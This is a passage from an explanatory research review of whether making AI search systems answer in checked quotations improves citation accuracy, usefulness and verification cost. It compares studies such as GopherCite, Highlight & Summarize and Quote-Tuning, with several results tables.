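The 480 questions were of four types: ordinary Google searches, searches asking for an explanation suited to a third-grader (aged eight or nine), questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and health questions from consumers. The researchers timed 31 annotators as they rated fluency and usefulness and judged the citations. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers divided each annotator's checking times by that person's average for quoted answers.

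### What readers gained and lost

The answers became more fluent and useful as they copied less. Usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the extracts to the answers GPT-4 wrote freely. However, the annotators used a scale from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise would require every extract to be rated 1 and every freely written answer 3. The researchers presumably rescaled the ratings, so the figure is better read as a large gain than as a tripling.

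Free answers were also harder to check than quoted ones. Their share of properly cited sentences was more than 50% lower, and their sentences took about three times as long to check. Rewording without changing the content added over 40% to the checking time. Unsupported sentences take longer to judge, but the pattern also held among fully supported sentences.

The next table gives citation recall for each system, calculated from the researchers' counts of sentences that failed.

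| Answer | Average length in words | Citation recall | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.00 |

(These counts cover all sentences. Among sentences that need a source, Gemini's rate was 15%.)

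The steep fall comes from the two systems that looked for citations after writing. Among the answers that started from quotations, entailed answers were 42% shorter than quoted ones and lost only five points of recall, which seems a good trade-off.

Failures are harder to see in entailed answers than in quoted ones. About two-thirds of the failed sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader notices at once, whereas four-fifths of those in entailed answers had a citation that didn't cover them. That works out to misleading citations in about 3% of the sentences in quoted answers, compared with 12% in entailed ones. An entailment check is therefore much more important for an answer in the writer's own words.

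### Evidence without a conclusion

One question was whether the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* had directors from the same country. The quoted answer contained two quotations naming the directors and two identifying one as Argentine and the other as British, but it did not include the conclusion, "no". The entailed answer opened with "No" and gave both nationalities in one sentence.

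No page in the collection compared the two directors, so there was no sentence to quote. The same is true of most comparisons, totals and explanations that draw on several pages. Quotations can supply the premises, but under a strict quotation rule the reader has to combine them.

Worledge and colleagues classified the flaws in quoted answers that missed the top usefulness rating. For questions that combined several articles, 53% of these answers gave premises without the conclusion, compared with 10% or less for other types of question. Paraphrasing the quotations didn't help, since a paraphrase must keep the same information. Usefulness improved only when the writer could draw a conclusion.

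About 26% of the quoted answers to these questions missed the top rating, compared with 31% for ordinary searches. The main problem with the answers to these questions was that they often left out what the user had asked for.

Excessive length was the most common fault overall. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the system gave nine quotations totalling 143 words, including how to prick a finger and where to put the test strip. The entailed answer took 68 words but blurred some details: a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes became "real-time" tracking, and an average over two to three months became one over "the past few months". These changes matter little for the question asked, but either could matter to someone choosing a device.

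Quoted answers also keep the source's vocabulary. A third-grader who asked about the Episcopal Church would have read that it has a "bicameral" convention. Of the weaker quoted answers to children's questions, 72% had an unsuitable style.

Still, about three-quarters of the quoted answers got the highest usefulness rating. Readers lose little from quotation when one or two sentences on a page already answer the question.

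### Quoting the facts and writing the rest

One compromise is to quote only the facts and let the model write the words between them. *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Google, collected 4,009 answers that people had written this way. Asked who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*, one writer copied each actor's name and production from its source, then joined them into one readable sentence.

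The researchers also prompted Google's PaLM 2 to write such answers and compared them with its ordinary answers with numbered citations. Raters found the partly quoted answers slightly less fluent but more comprehensive and more often correct. They also rated the partly quoted answers more than twice as fast per word. That figure probably overstates the time saved, because the raters were scoring other qualities at the same time and the partly quoted answers were longer, which spread any fixed effort, such as reading the question, over more words.

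Human-written answers scored almost perfectly on fluency, so the format can read well. Newer models may well match them by now.

Matching quotations to their sources doesn't check the words that connect them. Suppose one page contains "NASA delayed the launch" and another contains "engineers repaired the heat shield". If the writer joins these quotations with "because", both still match, although neither page contains the claim that the repair caused the delay. Quotations can also be too short for a match to mean much, as with a name or a year. And the format doesn't suit every question. Schuster and colleagues tested questions with several answers, in English, using Wikipedia.

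### Keeping the quotation one click away

The other compromise is to write fluent statements, each entailed by a quotation that readers can click to see. This keeps the answer short and lets the writer draw conclusions. But readers can't compare a claim with its evidence as easily, because the two don't appear together by default.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed several designs to eight young American users of AI chatbots. The users tended to prefer excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. They also tended to prefer lists that open within the answer to pop-up windows. One admitted to skipping the check when in a rush.

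People check AI answers far less than they say they do. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American users, Warren and colleagues found that nearly 95% claimed to verify chatbot answers some of the time. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing data from 900 Americans and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. The gap is probably too large to be explained by differences between the two groups and products, or by people verifying answers without clicking the links.

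Even people with a reason to check references often don't. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

None of these studies tested quotations that a program had checked. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*. In late 2025, they had 26 film-makers, journalists and other professionals edit scripts with two versions of an AI tool that quoted research documents. One version showed the quotations as plain text. The other underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how well it matched its source, and a click opened the document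 at the passage.

Participants hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times each in the second version, up from 3.5 in the first. But 525 of the 555 hovers in the second version were over the underlines, which the first version didn't have. Hovers over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell from about 90 to 30. Participants opened a source 2.6 times on average instead of 1.8, a difference that could easily be chance. They made brief visits to sources more often, which a link to the exact passage should encourage.

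The colours helped direct participants' attention to weakly matching quotations, which they hovered over 3.2 times each, compared with 0.9 for strong matches. The program flagged 84 of the 1,340 quotations, and the researchers found that 79 of these were wrong, including 37 fabrications and 36 attributed to the wrong source. They didn't review the unflagged quotations, so the study doesn't show how many errors the program missed.

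One participant called the quotations "a big wall of text". Hiding them until someone asks would fix that, but most readers would then never see them. It seems safer to design a pipeline as if nobody will open the quotations, and have programs and models do the checking.

### Facts that nobody can quote

Usefulness ratings don't show whether an answer left something out, because a reader who gets three accurate quotations can't tell that the page contained a relevant fourth. Models that select passages miss much of the relevant text, and some facts would be hard to quote even if selection were perfect.

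Some answers depend on facts spread over a page. If an article gives the launch date in its first paragraph and the landing date in its last, calculating the length of the flight requires both passages. The risk of missing a passage compounds with each one needed, as errors do between stages. If the page reader finds each passage 80% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find all three passages needed for an answer only 51% of the time.

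Answers often depend on several passages. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected about 7,000 summaries of Chinese search results, whose sentences cited 1.55 pages on average. Models of that time did worse when summarising whole pages instead of short snippets. A page reader should help by shortening the text for the writer, but only if it keeps every passage the answer needs.

A pronoun can cause the same loss within a single paragraph. When the quoted system in the study by Worledge and colleagues was asked who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, it copied a sentence saying that "she" had the role and won an Emmy for it. The quotation left out the actress's name, Elaine Stritch, which appeared elsewhere in the sources. GPT-4 supplied the name from memory when it rewrote the answer with permission to add information. This made the answer complete and correct, but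 the quotation in it still didn't support the name.

In a table of space missions, the cell "4" is meaningless without the row heading "Artemis II" and the column heading "Crew", which may be far away in the stored text. A page reader can quote the whole row and still lose the column heading. One remedy is for the program to copy the column headings along with each row. This works for looking up a single value, but it doesn't help with a total, a ranking or a trend, which the writer has to work out from many cells.

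A page can imply an answer without stating it. For example, an article that describes a spacecraft's four seats and their occupants implies a crew of four, even if it never gives the number. A page reader told to return only passages that answer the question might discard this article. The page reader should instead return the passages that imply the answer, and the writer should present the answer as an inference.

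Quotation is even harder to use for claims that something is absent. "The guideline sets no upper age limit" may be true and important, but it depends on the whole document, and no sentence in the guideline will match it. A pipeline can justifiably report only that it found no age limit in the text it saved.

When a source is in another language, a translated quotation is a paraphrase, and a string check can verify only the original wording. If the program translates the page before saving it, the check will compare quotations with the translation and miss any errors in it. The pipeline should save and quote the original, show a translation beside it, and give both to a judge that can read both languages. A reader who knows only one of the languages still has to trust the translation. Excluding foreign-language pages would be simpler, but it would often remove the best source on a local event.

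A strict system may also give no answer at all. In the 2024 study, the quotation-based systems declined 44 of 300 questions when they had to find their own sources, compared with 4 for GPT-4 answering from memory. They rightly declined 32 of the 44 because the search had found nothing suitable, but in the other 12 cases the sources did address the question. Given sources known to contain the answers, the same systems declined none of 300 different questions, while GPT-4 with citations added afterwards declined 28 and Gemini 42. Better search would therefore recover most of the missing answers.

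### Tokens and delay

At the lengths in the table, the reader sees roughly 76 tokens in a quoted answer and 44 in an entailed one, a small difference. Producing the quoted answer can take many more tokens. Ten drafts come to about 760, not counting the revision and the further calls that match each sentence to its quotations. Worledge and colleagues concede that their method is too slow and expensive for a deployed product.

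Page readers cost more, because they run on every page. Suppose a pipeline reads 20 pages and copies 200 tokens from each, using a model that writes 100 tokens a second. The output is 4,000 tokens, and each page takes two seconds. If the model instead returns block numbers, at about 25 tokens a page, the output falls to 500 tokens and each page takes a quarter of a second. Reading the pages in parallel avoids much of the delay but doesn't lower the bill. Numbered quotations save the writer's tokens in the same way.

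The entailment check adds more delay than the string check. The clinical study described earlier used three model calls per statement, at which rate an answer of 20 statements needs 60 calls. The calls can run in parallel, but if the pipeline shows a sentence before its check finishes, it may have to withdraw that sentence later. Users who are used to seeing an answer appear word by word will notice the wait for these checks, though probably not in a deep research report that already takes many minutes.

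### Limits on how much a system may quote

Even a well-designed quotation can be longer than the product allows. In May 2026, commenters on Arnold's proposal for answers in quotations posted what they described as system instructions, the text that a company places before a user's conversation. According to these posts, ChatGPT could quote at most 25 words from any one source except Reddit, and Claude could quote each source only once, in fewer than 15 words. The page reader in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, limited quotations to 125 characters.

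The limit in Claude Code is the best confirmed. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, found it by inspecting the running program, and the leaked code in *source dump of claude code* contains the same instruction. That instruction also requires the page reader to reword everything outside quotation marks. Pages from 119 approved sites, mostly technical documentation, are exempt, according to *How Claude Code Search Actually Works* (2026).

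The evidence for Claude's chat apps comes from leaked search instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduced in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The instructions allowed one quotation of under 15 words per response and forbade summaries of 30 words or more that could stand in for the original. Anthropic's *System prompts* page doesn't show whether the quotation limit still applies, because Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts it uses when web search is on.

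The published prompts are strict about copying. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 bars Claude from reproducing passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". Anthropic added the rule within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it over song lyrics, and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence. The only evidence for ChatGPT's 25-word limit is the commenter's report.

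Such limits interfere with the defence. The sentence about the spacecraft passing behind the Moon has 11 words and 70 characters, so it fits under all three limits, but it doesn't name the spacecraft. Adding the headline, "Artemis II to loop around the Moon", brings the total to 18 words and 105 characters, which is too long for Claude's reported limit. The system can't quote the headline separately either, because it is allowed only one quotation per source, so it has to leave out either the name or the evidence.

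Quotations in the 2024 study averaged 14.5 words, so many useful ones would exceed the length limit. A model under such a limit will tend to cut qualifications or support only part of a statement. Asking for fuller quotations reduced this problem in the clinical study.

Claude Code's rule against copying outside quotation marks makes the page reader paraphrase most of what it passes on, and no program can match a paraphrase to the page. Shilkov suggests that the design saves money, protects against hidden instructions in web pages and avoids copyright trouble, and he considers the occasional missing detail acceptable. It may well be acceptable for looking up how a piece of software works, but when someone needs to verify an answer, the rule removes the evidence at the stage where it would be most useful.

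Developers who build their own pipelines have more freedom because, as Willison points out, the prompts in Claude's apps don't apply to Anthropic's API. Copyright law still applies, and what it permits varies with the country and the use. One sensible arrangement is to keep long passages inside the pipeline for the judge to use in checking, and show readers a short excerpt with a link that highlights the full passage on the publisher's site.

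### Choosing a kind of answer

Extracts and quoted answers suit people who need the exact words and will do the reasoning themselves. Worledge and colleagues give as examples lawyers looking for relevant documents, doctors reading patient histories and researchers searching for papers. A lawyer who wants to know what a contract allows gains little from a more readable paraphrase of the clause, and could lose a case because a word was changed.

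Abstractive answers suit tasks where the user wants something new and an error does little harm, such as writing a slogan or a line of dialogue for a game, or suggesting gifts. A quotation rule would only hinder these tasks.

The hardest tasks are high-stakes ones that require rewriting. For example, a patient who can't follow a medical record needs simpler words than a quotation from it would provide. For these tasks, the researchers recommend a paraphrased or entailed answer, checked by an expert. A paraphrase is better when every detail matters, and an entailed answer is better when the reader mainly needs the conclusion.

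Most web searches fall somewhere between these cases. Entailed statements seem the best default for them, because they are short, can answer questions that no single page answers, and lost little citation recall when the writer started from quotations. Each statement should come with at least one whole-sentence quotation that opens beside it. The answer itself should use the source's exact words where a small change could do harm, as with a dose, a legal condition or a politician's promise. Where the answer is an inference, it should give the conclusion first and the premises directly underneath. For the two films, that would be "No", followed by the two quotations that give the directors' nationalities.

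## How much quotation lowers unsupported content

Measurements so far don't show that requiring quotations reliably lowers unsupported content. In the human-rated test that comes closest to requiring quotations, choosing passages before writing roughly halved the share of unsupported sentences in answers to questions, but roughly doubled it in summaries. Most newer experiments either show small effects or measure something else, such as whether the answer is correct.

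### The comparison that would settle it

The ideal experiment would run the pipeline twice with the same model, the same questions and the same saved pages for each question. In the first run, the page reader would return checked quotations, and the writer would tie every statement to one. In the second, the page reader would summarise each page in its own words, at about the same length as the quotations, and the writer would cite the pages. Judges who don't know which run an answer came from would then compare every statement with the full text of the saved pages.

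The researchers would need to report three numbers for each run:

unsupported rate = (unsupported statements) ÷ (all statements)

answer rate = (questions answered) ÷ (all questions)

completeness = (relevant facts in the answers) ÷ (relevant facts in the pages)

The percentage of statements that are unsupported is misleading on its own. Suppose an ordinary run produces 1,000 statements, 100 of them unsupported, and a run with quotation produces 400, 20 of them unsupported. Quotation has halved the unsupported rate, from 10% to 5%, but it has also reduced the number of supported statements from 900 to 380.

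The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. About 430 statements per run would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsupported statements from 10% to 5%, though the researchers would need somewhat more because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

None of the studies described here meets all these conditions, and their results are hard to combine. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* examined 300 metrics from 134 papers and found no common benchmark.

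### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, was an early attempt to train a model to quote. Menick and colleagues started with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and prompted it to answer questions with a quotation from a page found with Google. Paid raters picked out about 5,000 good answers to use as training examples. Raters also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 33,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

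The reward model provided the score for further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce output that scores well. It also picked the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each question. Software restricted the quotations to text on the page, so GopherCite couldn't fabricate one.

Raters then judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. The best versions of GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, and on 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On the factual questions, they came close to the 83.5% pass rate of reference answers with evidence chosen by people.

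These figures don't show how much quotation helped, because every version of GopherCite had to quote. Much of the success came from choosing among candidate answers. On the factual questions, one version passed 50% of the time with a single answer and 80% with the best of 64 answers.

The closest thing to a control tested Gopher, before this training, on the Reddit questions. When the model wrote its own quotation after the answer, 21% of answers passed, compared with 42% when a program searched the page for the sentences most similar to a finished answer. The program had some advantages, since it could return longer passages and choose among eight answers, but the result still doesn't support the idea that making a model quote is enough without this training.

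GopherCite did better when it could reply "I don't know". When it skipped the 30% of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, the pass rate rose to over 90% on the factual questions and over 80% on the Reddit ones.

Menick and colleagues also found that a supported answer can be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative. Gopher without quotations scored 21% on the second measure. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The researchers point out that the quotation format encourages this kind of error, because hardly any pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

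### Choosing passages before writing

The system that Slobodkin and colleagues built in 2024 is a closer test, because it selects passages first and writes each sentence from them. They compared it with two other ways of using the same model, Google's Gemini. One simply wrote the answer, without citations. The other, called ALCE, cited whole documents by number as it wrote. Human raters compared ALCE with the variant of the new system that combines planning and writing:

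| Task and measure | ALCE | Passages first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Questions: helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Questions: seconds to check an answer | 59 | 35 |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: seconds to check a summary | 47 | 22 |

The share of unsupported sentences in answers to questions fell from 12.4% to 5.6%, while in summaries it rose from 10.7% to 20.1%.

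The automatic judge described earlier gave a far larger gain on questions, from 50% to 89%. The seven-point gain found by human judges seems more believable, because the automatic judge may well have missed support in ALCE's longer cited texts. It compared each ALCE sentence with about 2,150 tokens of cited text, but each sentence from the new system with only about 48. ALCE also left 27% of its sentences without a citation.

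The longer citations probably favoured ALCE instead when humans did the rating. Of the 109 sentences that raters rejected in the new system's output, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same or a neighbouring sentence of the source. So some of the rise in unsupported sentences in summaries came from quotations that were too short, not from invented facts.

A later test in *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable. The researchers split the output into single facts and rewrote each to make sense alone, for instance by replacing "his views" with "Brett Kavanaugh's views". They rated 20 examples per task and found that the passages chosen in advance supported only about 54% of these facts in both tasks. When Gemini wrote without citations, the full source documents supported about 91% of its facts.

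These two figures can't be compared directly, since one is for short passages and the other for whole documents. The researchers didn't report how many of the passages-first system's facts the whole documents supported, so we can't tell whether choosing passages first reduces invention. But if only about 9% of facts are unsupported without any quotation, quotation can't lower that share by much.

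### Quoting from memory

Some researchers train or prompt models to quote text from their training data without giving them a source page. The simplest method is "According to" prompting, which Weller and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds an instruction such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia".

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used training instead. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to a question and ranks them by how much of their text occurs in Wikipedia. It then trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked of two answers of similar length. They measured quoting with a score called QUIP:

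QUIP = (25-character sequences in the answer that occur in Wikipedia) ÷ (all 25-character sequences in the answer)

On questions from Google users, a small Llama 2 model scored 34.9%. "According to" prompting raised the score only to 36.2%, while Quote-Tuning raised it to 54.5%. The largest increase in any of the Quote-Tuning experiments was 130%.

More quoting of this kind does not necessarily mean less unsupported content. A sequence of 25 characters is only about five words, the match can come from any article, and the answer doesn't identify the article. For example, the false statement "Artemis II entered orbit around the Moon" contains 16 such sequences. If a Wikipedia article about another spacecraft contains the last five words, at least five of the 16 match, so the statement scores at least 31%, which is close to the untrained model's average.

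There is some indirect evidence that the training also improves accuracy. The trained model did better on TruthfulQA, and when asked who had won the most MVP awards in American basketball, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, whereas the original model named LeBron James. But the researchers didn't check individual statements against a cited source.

A model that quotes from memory can invent the quotation. *GRACE* (2026) tested two small models on Canadian law, with and without giving them the relevant statute. Without the statute, both produced many more quotations that couldn't be traced to it. One of them, Qwen3-4B, also quoted more often, at 0.9 quotations per answer instead of 0.3.

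### Turning quotation on and off

The best recent comparison comes from *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025), a Microsoft security project meant to stop users from manipulating company chatbots. In this system, one model picks passages from the retrieved documents, a program makes sure they are verbatim, and a second model writes the answer from those passages without seeing the question. The comparison system gave the question and the same documents to a single model.

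The main test used documents about invented people and events, so a correct answer had to come from the document rather than the model's memory. The most accurate version with extraction got 95% right, against 94% for the standard system. On biomedical questions, where memory could help, the scores were 89% and 86%. Extraction therefore improved accuracy only slightly.

About a tenth of the questions about invented people and events had no answer in the document. The last column estimates the minimum amount of unsupported content, assuming that exactly 10% of these questions were unanswerable and that any answer to an unanswerable question is unsupported.

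| System | Unanswerable questions declined | Unsupported answers per 100 questions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no extraction | 24% | 7.6 |
| Model copies passages | 20% | 8.0 |
| Model answers, then copies passages in the same reply | 40% | 6.0 |
| Model answers, then copies passages in a second step | 1% | 9.9 |
| Model gives only the start and end of each passage | 43% | 5.7 |
| Small extraction model trained on similar questions | 99% | 0.1 |

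The version with 95% accuracy almost never declined to answer. It answered first, then searched for supporting text, and usually found something. The small trained model nearly always detected when there was nothing to quote, but it answered only about 61% of the answerable questions correctly. None of the six did well on both measures.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) measured hallucination directly in research agents. In its full system, each claim has a 120-character snippet as evidence, while the comparison system criticises and revises its own draft. The hallucination rate was 21.7% for the full system and 25.9% for the comparison system, from samples of 38 and 34. The difference of 4.2 points has a standard error of about 8.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point fall to a 12-point rise. Detecting a difference of this size would take about 30 times as much data.

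The snippets in the full system were also no more likely to entail its claims, with average scores of 0.338 and 0.340, probably because the claims were broad conclusions, which a short snippet can rarely support. The two systems differed in other ways too, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of the snippets.

Copying looks better in tests of the page reader's job alone. *EffComp* (2026) used three small commercial models to check whether shortened texts followed from the originals. The models flagged unsupported content in 25% of texts from a method that copies, compared with 34% and 53% for two methods that write new summaries. But text that is only copied should have almost no unsupported content. Either the models made many mistakes or the cuts often changed the meaning, so the exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful.

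The copied text also has to stay readable. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025), replacing the source with a compressed numerical code lowered the share of supported content in the output by 30 to 50 points. LLMLingua, a program that deletes less informative words and keeps the rest, did less damage. But in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which tested 122 combinations of components, average faithfulness to the retrieved text was still lower with LLMLingua (0.70) than without it (0.78).

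### Studies that measured accuracy instead

The largest reported gains are in correct answers. Bezerra and Weigang (2025), in *LLMQuoter*, gave three older models either a long text or quotations from it, and asked 600 questions that combine facts from Wikipedia:

| Model | Correct with full text | Correct with quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 24.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 83.0% |
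| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 88.5% |

These gains are larger than a real pipeline would get, because Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the quotations after seeing the correct answers. Bezerra and Weigang trained a small model to choose quotations without the answers, and its choices matched Gemini's fairly well, with an F1 of 69%. But they didn't test how well other models answered using the small model's quotations. The gain was also smaller for stronger models, so it may be small for current ones.

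Results are more complicated for agents that store evidence as they work. *LongHarness* (2026) keeps a store of evidence and a running conclusion that guides further searches. Removing both lowered accuracy by 4.5 and 7.8 points on two versions of a test. Removing only the conclusion lowered it more, by 5.3 and 9.4 points, so the evidence store seems to have been no help without the conclusion. *RhinoInsight* (2025) found that a module for auditing evidence improved scores on research tasks, but it didn't count unsupported statements either.

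Choosing evidence can even cause errors at a later stage. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) checks whether scientific papers support the claims that cite them. When it used a language model to extract passages, it found more evidence but its precision fell. Ordinary passage retrieval worked better, probably because the model tended to extract text that was relevant but not strong evidence.

*VeriCite* (2025) tested a system built on a small Llama 3 model by removing one stage at a time. Answers became clearly less correct without the stage that selects evidence. Removing the entailment check left correctness about the same, but it lowered citation quality much more than removing evidence selection did. The check may therefore do more than evidence selection to reduce unsupported content.

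### Other reasons for a lower rate

Declining to answer is the simplest way to lower the rate of unsupported content. For every 100 factual questions, if GopherCite answers them all, 80 answers pass and 20 fail. If it answers only 70, 63 pass (90%) and seven fail. Declining the other 30 avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones. The trade-off is better on the Reddit questions, where declining avoids 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones.

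A strict quotation rule can also lower the rate of unsupported content by making the system say less, even if no one intends that. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a program drops every finding that has no valid quotation, and the system abstains if no findings are left. This is sensible for fact-checking, but a study of such a system has to count the abstentions.

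*EVIDENT* (2026) shows the same trade-off in web agents. An agent built on Gemini completed 87% of English tasks, and 56% with proper evidence. When told to use no internal knowledge, it completed 71%, and 49% with evidence. Adding worked examples lowered the figures to 61% and 46%. The researchers reasonably treat this as a failure, because the agent completed fewer tasks with evidence. But if the tasks with proper evidence are all among the completed ones, the share of completed tasks that lacked it also fell, from 36% to 32% and then 26%. Whether the instruction helped depends on how bad an unsupported success is compared with no answer.

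Answer length also affects the results, especially when researchers count how many answers contain any unsupported statement. If each statement has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with ten statements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, while an answer with four has about a 19% chance. A quotation rule that shortens answers will therefore seem to make them more reliable, even if each statement is just as likely to be unsupported as before.

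The choice of scoring method can easily create or hide an effect. One of Cherubin and Paverd's scores counts how many of an answer's words occur in the relevant passage. The standard system scored 0.76 and the versions in which a language model extracts passages scored about 0.69, because the standard system copied more of the wording. The most accurate of those versions was right just as often as the standard system. An answer made entirely of quotations would do well on this score even if it didn't answer the question.

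The results from judge models also depend strongly on their instructions. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) told models that check legal citations to look for the quoted words and for support on the specific page. This raised their recall on hard cases by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points, more than most effects that quotation studies report.

Two less obvious faults spoiled comparisons in other studies:

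- *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested an instruction to answer only from the supplied facts. That prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program could read more easily than free prose. A backup method for reading prose raised the score without the instruction by 8.5 points and left the other score unchanged. The researchers decided not to report an effect.
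- *MuninAI* (2026) found no difference between two systems in three runs because its log had missed some of the passages that the agent retrieved. The judge couldn't find support in text it never received.

Finally, a gain may come entirely from choosing better text rather than from copying it exactly. It is unclear how much the choice of pages matters. Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval was the main influence on citation quality, whereas *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found no correlation between retrieval quality and faithfulness (r = −0.01).

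To separate the effect of exact wording from the effect of passage selection, a study would need to choose the passages once, then give the writer either the exact words or a paraphrase. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin came close to this when they had GPT-4 reword answers made of quotations. Citation recall fell only from 90% to 89%, so exact wording may do little by itself to prevent unsupported statements.

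Companies' own figures rarely separate these causes. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that the share of hallucinated responses fell from 4.8–6.2% in simpler systems to under 0.1% in the full support agent. The company changed several things at once, a language model judged the responses, and the agent didn't have to quote. The result suggests very low rates are possible with a controlled set of help articles, but it isn't evidence that quotation reduces hallucination.

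### The evidence side by side

The table gives the result with quotation or extraction first, unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Passages chosen first, or citations while writing | Sentences fully supported, by human rating | Questions: 94.4% and 87.6%. Summaries: 79.9% and 89.3% | Short passages against whole documents |
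| Menick and colleagues | Untrained Gopher quotes, or a program finds evidence afterwards | Answers plausible and supported | 21% and 42% | The program could use longer passages and choose among answers |
| Cherubin and Paverd | Verbatim passages, or full documents | Correct answers | 95% and 94%; 89% and 86% | No count of unsupported statements |
| *Beyond Self-Critique* | Claims tied to snippets, or self-criticism | Hallucination rate | 21.7% and 25.9%, no significant difference | Very small samples, and other differences between the systems |
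| *EffComp* | Copied extracts, or two kinds of new summary | Unsupported condensed texts | 25%, against 34% and 53% | Doubtful judges, and no test of the final answer |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Copied snippets, or written notes | Citation precision | 94.1% and 87.6% | One system and 50 questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quotations that must support every point, or short quotations | Statements fully supported, among those with a matching quotation | 11 points higher on average | Every model had to quote |
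| *VeriCite* | Stages removed one at a time | Correctness and citation quality | Removing the entailment check hurt citations most | One small model |
| Bezerra and Weigang | Quotations, or full text | Correct answers | 13 to 38 points higher | The model choosing quotations had seen the answers |
| *LongHarness* | Evidence store and running conclusion, or neither | Correct answers | 4.5 and 7.8 points higher | The store didn't help without the conclusion |
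| *EVIDENT* | Told to use no internal knowledge, or no such rule | English tasks completed with evidence | 49% and 56% | No quotation requirement |
| Zhang, Marone and colleagues | Quote-Tuning, or the original model | Text that matches Wikipedia | 54.5% and 34.9% | Matching text need not support the statement |
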